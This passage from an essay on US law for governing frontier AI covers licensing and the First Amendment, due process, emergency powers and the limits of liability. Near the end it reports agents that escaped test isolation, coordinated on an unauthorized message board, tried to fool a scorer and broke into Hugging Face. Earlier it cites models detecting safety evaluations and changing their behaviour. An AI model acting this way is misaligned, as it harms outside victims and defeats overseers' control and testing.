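A licensing scheme could fall under several rows at once. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's output, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. Testing whether a model evades its operator's controls looks more like regulating conduct. Mark and Scher expect a mixture and advise drafters to prepare for the stricter standard. They think a rule could meet that standard by specifying which information creates a high risk, perhaps borrowing the categories in developers' safety policies.

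Research would be harder to restrict. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, including a private scholar. If Congress applied the same idea to AI research, the government would be forbidding publication outright. The test in the table's last row comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher treat it as the standard that a secrecy scheme for AI would have to meet, and in September 2025 they thought the government lacked the hard evidence to meet it.

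Requiring disclosure instead of licences would reduce these problems but not end them, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can compel people to say. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state rules requiring AI firms to disclose information may violate the amendment, with California as an early test.

### What due process requires

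The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law. Developers have no fundamental right to innovate, so a due process challenge to a licensing law would be about procedure. Mark and Scher consider the risk to such a law negligible if its drafters plan for it.

Due process protects a benefit that someone is entitled to, not one they merely hope to receive. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university owed no hearing to a lecturer whose one-year contract it chose not to renew. By the same reasoning, a developer applying for its first licence would have a weaker claim than one that stood to lose an existing licence. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state when the entitlement begins and to let licences expire unless the holder renews them.

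Revoking a licence requires more care. Georgia used to suspend an uninsured motorist's driving licence after an accident, without considering fault, unless the motorist posted security for the damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing first on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. In other cases, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error and the burden of extra procedure on the government. They also let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, as when a city seizes spoiled food. A statute could therefore allow immediate suspension of an imminently dangerous model, with a prompt hearing afterwards, and require a hearing before any other revocation. The developer might still claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, a question that Mark and Scher don't address.

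Clear standards also protect applicants from hostile officials. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in its lawsuit over measures that the Pentagon had taken against the company. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) quotes her statement that invoking national security doesn't entitle the government "to punish and retaliate against government critics". A separate, narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling concerned retaliation rather than licensing, but an agency that could refuse a licence to any model it considered unsafe would have an easy way to punish a critic, and a court would have few standards for judging the refusal.

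### Power from Congress

An agency can act only within the authority Congress has given it, and recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to find new authority in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as allowing a plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that a step with such large economic and political consequences needed clear authorization from Congress, a principle called the major questions doctrine.

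Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing frontier models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards, but its statute gives it no power to penalize companies that don't follow them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys eleven groups of existing powers and also concludes that a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Some of those powers could still support narrower measures, such as the export controls of June 2026.

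In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. But when Congress has given an agency discretion within constitutional limits, "courts must respect the delegation" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024). Courts also still defer to agencies on findings of fact and discretionary decisions (*After Chevron*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

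If Congress requires a licence for "frontier models" without defining the term, a judge will decide whether a licensed model needs a new licence after a company makes small changes to it, and the agency's view will not bind the judge. Courts should give the agency's choice much more respect if the statute instead tells the agency to define by rule which modified models need a new licence, and gives it a principle to follow. Under either statute, courts would defer to the agency's finding that a particular model can carry out a cyberattack.

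Claiming an emergency doesn't reliably give the government a power that the statute lacks. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined that part. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Drafters can draw a similar lesson from both approaches, because all six justices refused to find a sweeping power in a statute that never mentioned it.

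Congress can also remove procedural obstacles. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final version. The White House reviews important rules before publication. The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires approval when an agency asks ten or more persons the same questions. Mark and Scher recommend exempting AI licensing from public comment and White House review. The agency would still have to give reasons for its criteria, because courts strike down arbitrary rules.

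### The obstacles sorted by depth

| How deep the obstacle lies | Examples | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting can avoid it | Vague standards; no deadline; no appeal to a court; no hearing before revocation | Write the safeguards into the bill |
| A statute can remove it | No agency with power to license; slow rulemaking procedures | Ask Congress to grant the power in plain words and shorten the procedures |
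| Only courts or an amendment can remove it | First Amendment protection for code or outputs; strict scrutiny; the rule against stopping publication | Choose a design that can survive an unfavourable ruling |

Constitutional limits restrict some licensing designs far more than others. A rule that applies only to paid access may raise few speech problems, while a ban on publishing research would restrict the most strongly protected activity in the table. Whether licensing is constitutional therefore depends on what the licence covers.

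A first draft might allow the Commerce Department to refuse a licence for "any frontier model it considers unsafe". An author who knows the law would revise it to explicitly grant the power to prohibit release and list the dangerous capabilities that justify a refusal. The revision would also set a review deadline, provide for hearings and emergency suspensions, and let the developer appeal, with the burden of proof on the government. The review deadline in the American AI Security Act and the expedited hearing in the FRONTIER Act are examples of such safeguards.

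The author would probably drop controls on research papers. She would also cover paid access and the publication of weights in separate provisions, with a clause that keeps one in force if a court strikes down the other. These changes have drawbacks. The agency would have to allow the release of some models that it could neither clear nor prove dangerous, and if the courts protected the publication of weights, the remaining provision would not cover the models that are hardest to recall.

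### Whether courts would adapt to a new danger

Someone who thinks AI could kill very large numbers of people may reply that courts have adjusted doctrine to serious threats before. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. After the September 11 attacks, an appeals court let aviation agencies skip public comment on rules for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk, even though the agencies did not issue the rules until 2003.

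These cases support a narrower conclusion than the reply requires. The order against *The Progressive* never reached the Supreme Court, because the government dropped its case once a newspaper had published similar material. A model's weights would be just as hard to contain once one copy had leaked. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would strengthen terrorists much as training does in *Holder*. But the law in *Holder* covered help given in coordination with named groups, and the justices did not extend their ruling to independent speech. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download is much closer to an independent speaker.

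Courts have also refused to relax legal limits on the government during wars and declared emergencies. The Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers during the Vietnam War. In 2022, a federal district judge struck down the mask mandate for public transport, partly because the CDC had skipped public comment without good cause. In 2026, six Supreme Court justices rejected the tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers.

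Licences are also hard to defend in court because they apply before any harm occurs, and judges are most likely to accept a restriction when the government can show them the danger. Strong test evidence that a particular model is dangerous would help, so a law that first requires testing and disclosure could produce the evidence that later justifies a licence. Some constitutional doctrine may well change in the government's favour, but a drafter can't lobby the justices or choose when they hear a case. She can much more reasonably assume that Congress might pass a new statute than that the Supreme Court will reinterpret the First Amendment to uphold it.

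## Democratic legitimacy and the appeal to emergency

Legitimacy, in the moral sense, is an institution's right to make binding decisions. An institution can act lawfully and effectively without it, so a licensing law could survive every court challenge even if nobody had the right to impose it. Social scientists also use the word to mean that people accept an institution's authority, which is easier to observe but doesn't establish the moral right, since a population may accept a government that has no right to rule it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses this second sense and links acceptance to whether decisions come with reasons, have an identifiable author and are open to challenge.

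Supporters of working within existing arrangements can claim democratic legitimacy, because elected legislatures made most of the present rules. People who fear a catastrophe may answer that the danger is great enough to override that claim.

### The argument from coercion

The democratic case for present arrangements has four steps:

1. Rules for frontier AI coerce people, because the state punishes those who disobey.
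2. The state may coerce people only through procedures that they share as equals.
3. In a constitutional democracy, the existing procedures have that standing.
4. So people who propose rules should work within existing arrangements.

Premise 1 is plainly true of licensing, but it is true of a voluntary testing scheme only if officials threaten the companies that decline. It also leaves out what developers do to everyone else. A company whose model helps criminals break into hospital networks puts patients at risk who had no say in the model's release. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* points out that private firms already set norms for speech, visibility and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions that the public recognizes as sources of authority. If the state declines to regulate, these decisions stay with the firms. Imposing a risk isn't strictly coercion, but anybody who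 objects to coercion because it subjects people to someone else's will should be uneasy about imposed risks too.

The usual defence of premise 2 starts from people's disagreement about how dangerous AI is and what they would give up to be safer. A procedure that counts them equally gives the losers a reason to accept the result. The main alternative to such a procedure is rule by experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines a parallel argument about who should choose the values that developers build into AI systems. Supporters of that argument have to show that those values can coerce users, that such coercion would be unjustified by default, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent the wrong.

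For regulation, the last of these is the hardest to show. A panel of biologists can judge better than a legislature whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk a country should accept in exchange for faster drug research. Legislatures often deal with this by setting the standard themselves and letting an agency apply it. Premise 2 is plausible if it allows this kind of delegation.

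Premise 3 is weaker. Levinson argues in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution* that the Constitution is written in the name of the people but sets up a representative system designed to leave them very little power of their own. Wyoming and California each elect two senators, although California has more than sixty times as many residents, and 41 senators can usually block a bill. Most voters could want licensing for years without getting it, so the absence of a licensing law is poor evidence that citizens decided against one.

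Existing procedures also leave out many of the people whom AI affects. If a model released in California helps somebody cause a pandemic, most of the victims will probably live in other countries and have had no vote on American law. Future people have no vote anywhere. How much this matters depends on why people should have a say in a decision. If they should have one because the law coerces them, the American developers it coerces already do. If they should have one because the decision affects their vital interests, foreigners have a complaint whether Congress restricts a model or permits it. They would have the same complaint about a new American statute, so their exclusion is mainly an argument for international procedures, or for giving their interests more weight in domestic ones.

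Industry may also have captured some of the existing governance arrangements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites criticism that the process for drafting the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI gave companies better access than it gave civil society groups. Rost also notes that American officials negotiated the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 with company executives, without public deliberation or legislation.

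These defects are good reasons to reform the procedures and to defer less to their results so far, but they don't give anyone else the authority to decide. A researcher who thinks the Senate is unfair still has to name a fairer body to make the decision, and can't substitute her own judgement about AI risk.

### New law through old procedures

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premises are about procedures for making law, but the conclusion is about the laws and agencies that exist now. Congress can use the same procedures to replace those laws, so a drafter who assumes a new statute is making a forecast about Congress, possibly a bad one, but is not being undemocratic.

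| Proposal | Follows lawmaking procedures? | Keeps current law? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests models that developers volunteer | Yes | Yes |
| Congress passes a licensing statute | Yes | No |
| Congress and the states amend the Constitution to allow stricter controls | Yes | No |
| The president requires licences under an old statute that never mentions them | Doubtful | In name |
| The president requires licences with no statutory power at all | No | No |

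The democratic argument rules out the last proposal in the table and casts doubt on the one above it, which is a form of the existing-arrangements approach. When officials stretch an old power to cover a new technology, as they arguably did in controlling model releases in 2026, they rely on authority granted by legislators who may never have considered the question. A new statute would have more democratic legitimacy. Respect for procedure requires people to obey current law, but gives them no reason to stop trying to change it.

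### Six arrangements, scored

Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, offers a rough check on how much legitimacy existing arrangements have. He asked the same six questions about each of six arrangements and rated every answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

On legitimacy, Rost asks whether an arrangement offers public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Non-domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, so he asks whether those affected can challenge and override decisions. His other questions cover accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt the system), subsidiarity (whether decisions sit at the lowest level that works) and resilience under stress.

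| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Strained or failing, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | 3 |
| International nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strained | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | 4 |
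| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | 6 |

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, does best. Its reviewers rely on evidence that any qualified person could examine, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can recall products. Rost considers the EU AI Act the most democratically authorized AI regulation in the world, but he rates it lower than the FDA because its risk categories are hard to justify to the people they affect, and because standards bodies without a democratic mandate turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications. British ministers created the AI Security Institute without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. An institution can therefore exist and do useful work with little democratic authority.

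Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. He suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system, whereas citizens have to understand a decision to judge the reasons for it or contest it. If he is right, better-designed agencies could improve control over AI sooner than they improve its legitimacy.

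The evidence for this pattern is thin. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and non-domination in five, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. One different rating would put legitimacy level with corrigibility. Rost designed the framework and made all the ratings himself, and he accepts that another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them.

The sample also can't separate the capability of the AI from the maturity of the institution. The FDA has regulated since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Without those commitments and the nuclear comparison, the four remaining cases have 3, 1, 3 and 4 strained or failing ratings, in order of increasing capability. Rost says four cases would not support even a hypothesis. He offers his patterns as hypotheses for independent raters to test.

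The commitments score worst on legitimacy partly because of his definitions, under which an arrangement fails if private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorization. But the commitments do fit that description. They also require no new law, so a drafter who kept them to preserve democratic legitimacy would be choosing the least democratically legitimate arrangement.

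### The emergency argument

Some people think the danger is too urgent for new legislation. Their argument runs:

1. Advanced AI could soon do irreversible harm on a vast scale.
2. Ordinary lawmaking is too slow to prevent it.
3. When ordinary lawmaking can't prevent such harm, officials may set it aside.
4. So officials may control AI development without waiting for a legislature.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest account of what extreme risk might require. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

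Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would soon have discovered it. Bostrom even supposes that President Roosevelt wins support for a ban on nuclear physics and that the Supreme Court finds a way to uphold it. The secret still gets out, because students guess it, employees leak it and foreign scientists find it for themselves. So the example shows that a government could override every legal limit and still fail to contain a dangerous discovery.

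The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, at some point it will produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing gravely illegal acts;
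- no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake;
- people and states have widely varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce a black ball. One danger he describes is a race in which the leading developer must either launch a superintelligent system before it is safe or lose its lead to a less cautious rival.

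He argues that general protection would take extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He also argues that governments can't safely wait for the danger to become obvious, since a surveillance system would take years to build and they might get only hours or days of warning. A government could build the system early and leave most of it unused, though he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and carry a risk of its own.

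Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government, though he does not claim that they are small, and he does not judge whether such powers would be desirable overall. The hypothesis gives one reason to build them, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

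So he doesn't endorse the emergency argument. He does remark that the hypothesis doesn't require the stabilizing power to use only legitimate means, and that one dominant country imposing its will on the rest could be enough. But that is a claim about what would prevent devastation, and premise 3 is about what officials have a right to do. His point about timing even favours ordinary legislation, because it supports creating safeguards while legislators still have time to debate them.

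Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take a more moderate line that suits people with different political starting points. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI is coming and ask which way that should shift a person's existing views. They argue that if such AI made a cheap doomsday device possible, stopping it could require "extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance, restraint, and cooperation". Someone who cares deeply about ordinary procedure could accept this and become somewhat more open to faster executive action, without concluding that procedure no longer matters. Hanson (2018), by contrast, doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and stresses the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

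Premise 2 also needs more support than it usually gets. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, so American procedure can be fast when legislators agree. They have often been slow on AI because they disagree about the danger or the cost. In those cases, an official who bypasses them is overruling their judgement, and the need for speed doesn't by itself justify that.

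### Who declares the emergency, and who ends it

Unlike an attack on a city, which everyone can see, the danger from an unreleased model may be visible only to its developer and a few government testers. Rost also cites research in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. Whoever declares an AI emergency may therefore be relying on evidence that the public can't check and experts can't fully trust.

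The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. *The Emergency Constitution*, by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004), describes how differently constitutions have handled that decision. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president decide both that an emergency exists and how long it lasts. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in 1961 against an attempted military revolt in Algeria, reasonably in Ackerman's view, but kept the powers for months after the revolt had collapsed. The Roman Republic separated the roles. When the Senate called for a dictator, the consuls could appoint one but not themselves, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. About ninety men held the post over three centuries, and none overstayed. A comparable rule for AI would bar an agency from declaring the emergency that gives it the power to stop releases.

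Officials also make mistakes, and the harm depends on the measure. During the Second World War the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and in *Korematsu* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the policy in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black, a noted civil libertarian. Congress granted compensation only in 1988, and the Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018. Wrongly delaying a model for a month would cost money and postpone some benefits, but officials could correct the mistake by lifting the order. The risk of error is a strong objection to mass surveillance or detention and a much weaker one to a short delay.

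Political harm can be irreversible, as human extinction is. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Someone who fears extinction therefore can't justify every political harm by saying that only extinction is irreversible.

Emergency powers can be abused even if no one had bad intentions at the start. The broad emergency clauses of Germany's Weimar constitution helped the Nazis take power, so the drafters of the postwar constitution restricted such powers. Ackerman adds that a governing party can exploit an emergency in an election by presenting a vote against the party as disloyal. Governments would be similarly tempted to abuse powers over AI, given that a federal judge has already found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

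An emergency over AI might have no natural end. A war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty, but developers will go on building more capable models, and nobody can recall leaked weights. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under a declared state of emergency since its founding, because its parliament could renew the declaration every year by a simple majority.

Emergency powers may still be justified. If the law provides none, officials facing a real disaster will probably act anyway, without limits set in advance. Ackerman makes a similar point about terrorism and proposes writing the limits into law before an emergency occurs.

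### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman's essay responds to the September 11 attacks. He feared a cycle in which each attack would lead to repressive laws that outlasted the panic, so he wanted a temporary regime that would grow steadily harder to renew through what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator".

| Period | Approval needed | Votes in a full Senate | Votes in a full House |
|---|---|---|---|
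| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | Executive alone | None | None |
| Next two months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Every later two months | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Ackerman would allow the first legislative period to last three months. The percentages are his, and the vote totals are those percentages applied to the US Congress. After about six months, 21 senators could end the emergency. This gives a president reason to use the powers sparingly, because he will soon need his opponents' votes. The government also couldn't let an emergency lapse and immediately declare a new one by simple majority, because the threshold would fall only as gradually as it rose.

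Rising thresholds would also tempt a president to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would choose the one it found least objectionable. After the emergency, another committee led by the opposition would have a year to report publicly on how the government had used its powers.

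South Africa's constitution already raises the vote needed to continue an emergency, but only once. A majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency at first, but later extensions of up to three months need 60%. Ackerman thinks one increase is too few, since the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats when he wrote and could have renewed an emergency on its own. Poland instead limits an emergency to ninety days, with a single extension of sixty. Ackerman objects that a fixed limit ends the legal emergency even if the real one continues, which encourages officials to break the law.

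The design doesn't fully fit AI. Ackerman wrote it for attacks that terrify the public without threatening the state's survival, and he concedes that much broader powers might be a plausible response to a threat to that survival. If a president suspends the release of a model because testers find that it can design a pandemic pathogen, public fear may fade over six months, but the model will be just as capable. If the suspension works, legislators will see no disaster and may decide that the suspension was never needed.

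The escalator could still lead to ordinary legislation. The renewal vote after about four months would need 70 senators, whereas a normal licensing bill needs 60 senators in practice, plus a majority of the House and the president's signature. Supporters of the suspension would find it easier to pass a statute than to keep the emergency going. Four months is a short time to write a statute, so they would do better to have a draft ready.

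Other scholars soon objected to the proposal. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) begin *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* by warning about the fashion for leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. In *The Priority of Morality*, David Cole (2004) accuses Ackerman of a moral blind spot. He opens with Attorney General John Ashcroft's campaign of preventive detention after September 11, in which Ashcroft promised to use every law in his power. That example suggests that no escalator can restrain officials who stretch ordinary statutes without ever declaring an emergency.

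Ackerman accepts that Americans won't adopt his plan as a constitutional amendment and suggests that Congress enact much of it as a statute. A later Congress could repeal that statute by an ordinary vote. Under the present law, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency each year without Congress, and since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling Congress has needed his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses, to end one. In February 2019 the House voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and in March 59 senators did the same. Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him, so the emergency continued, whereas under Ackerman's rules it would have expired at the first vote.

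## What existing law already covers, and where it stops

Developers have to obey general laws even without an AI statute or a declared emergency. If a company's software injures someone, deceives a customer or breaks into a computer, existing laws may apply. Relying on these laws is practical because they already bind developers and judges have decades of precedent to work from. Because they are general, they also tend to outlast particular technologies, whereas a statute that defines frontier models by computing power may need revision whenever training methods change.

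### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared the new subject of cyberlaw to a course on horses. Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, horse kicks and careless vets, but he argued that a course collecting them would be shallow, and that students do better to learn contract and tort law and apply it to horses. Easterbrook also doubted that lawmakers understood computers well enough to write good special rules. He still saw a place for some new law, and suggested creating property rights online where none existed, so that people could bargain over them.

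Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that behaviour is regulated by social norms, markets and architecture as well as by law, and that on the internet the architecture is code. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop, where the clerk can see that a customer is a child. The owner of a 1990s website couldn't see who was visiting, so the same ban achieved much less online unless somebody changed the software.

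Easterbrook is writing about how rules are worded and Lessig about the facts that make them work, so both can be right. Anyone who wants to apply an old rule to AI should ask which facts about people the rule depends on. For example, a ban on hacking works mainly because hackers are people who know what they are doing and don't want to go to prison.

Enforcers have tended to side with Easterbrook. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories in 2025 reminding businesses and healthcare organizations that existing state law applies when they develop, sell or use AI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

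A general prohibition still applies to people who use a new tool to break it, but general prohibitions may not cover every harm that AI can do, and officials may not enforce them. The FTC finalized an order in December 2024 against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, then set the order aside a year later under new leadership. Congress could also exempt AI companies from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the companies were asking for such an exemption and that he opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

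*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the CSET study) and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader reason to expect existing institutions to cope. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganize around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, courts and regulators will have time to adapt. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of failure, and warn that restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could do harm by concentrating power. They would control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

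This argument is strongest for harms that arise as hospitals, banks and employers adopt AI. It is weaker for harms that arise inside a developer's laboratory, because slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent them.

### What each body of law reaches

Tort law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and sometimes for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. It has handled some AI cases easily. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

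Consumer-protection law lets officials act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public. As PPC Land (2026) reports, the complaint combines a deceptive-practices claim with claims of negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Deception claims depend on what a company has told people, so they give a cautious company a reason to say less about safety.

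The main federal computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. It applies whether the criminal uses an AI model to break in or writes the code by hand.

Sector-specific laws mostly apply to the organization that uses the AI. A lender has to obey the rules on credit discrimination whether a person or a model turns down the applicant, and a hospital has to protect patients' records whether a person or a model handles them. Competition law also applies, mainly when developers coordinate with each other.

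### The limits of suing afterwards

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful enough. Liability has an advantage when the firm understands its own risks better than a regulator could, which is probably true of frontier developers. It works badly when the firm couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a successful suit.

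Suppose a precaution reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would do harm H, the firm has assets A, and victims would win their case with probability q. The expected benefits of the precaution each year are

to society: Δp × H

to the firm: Δp × q × min(H, A).

Bankruptcy limits the damages a firm can be made to pay, so liability can give it too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm worth $100 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and that a precaution would halve the yearly risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Society would gain $500 million a year. The firm would save $50 million in expected damages if victims were certain to win in court, and $25 million if they had an even chance. If it considered only damages, it would refuse to spend $200 million on the precaution, although society would gain more than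 twice that. Managers also care about their reputations and consciences, which this calculation omits.

The need to prove causation can lower q a great deal. If a terrorist consulted two models, a textbook and a friend with a biology degree, victims suing the developer of one model would have to show that its answers made a difference. The developer would also argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than the model, was the legal cause.

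Lawsuits also give the public little information before a release. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents only once they have a case, usually after something has gone wrong. Attorneys general can investigate earlier, but they need to know where to look.

Compulsory insurance would help with the shortage of assets, up to the amount insurers would cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, so that developers pay in advance for disasters too large to compensate. Courts already award punitive damages, but normally only for outrageous conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that cost its victim $1 million would therefore rarely support an award close to the expected cost of a catastrophe.

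### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models ran as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack primarily to an internal research model and acknowledges that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

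OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

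Several existing duties might apply to these events.

| Possible duty | Who would owe it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to access computers without authorization | OpenAI or its staff | No sign that any person intended the access |
| To take reasonable care | OpenAI, towards those it could foreseeably harm | Somebody with a recoverable loss has to sue |
| Not to engage in unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI | Linking internal tests to what it told the public |
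| Not to create a public nuisance | OpenAI | An old doctrine with uncertain limits |
| To report critical safety incidents to California | OpenAI | A narrow definition of such incidents |
| To keep the security promises in its 2025 restructuring agreement | OpenAI alone | No other developer made the same agreement |

The CFAA, the obvious law for a break-in, fits this one badly because even its provision on reckless damage requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not pursue a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that after several such incidents a developer can hardly claim not to know what its agents might do. But knowing that a test might lead to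 a break-in isn't the same as intending one, so his argument supports a negligence claim better than a criminal charge. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes suits over negligent software design.

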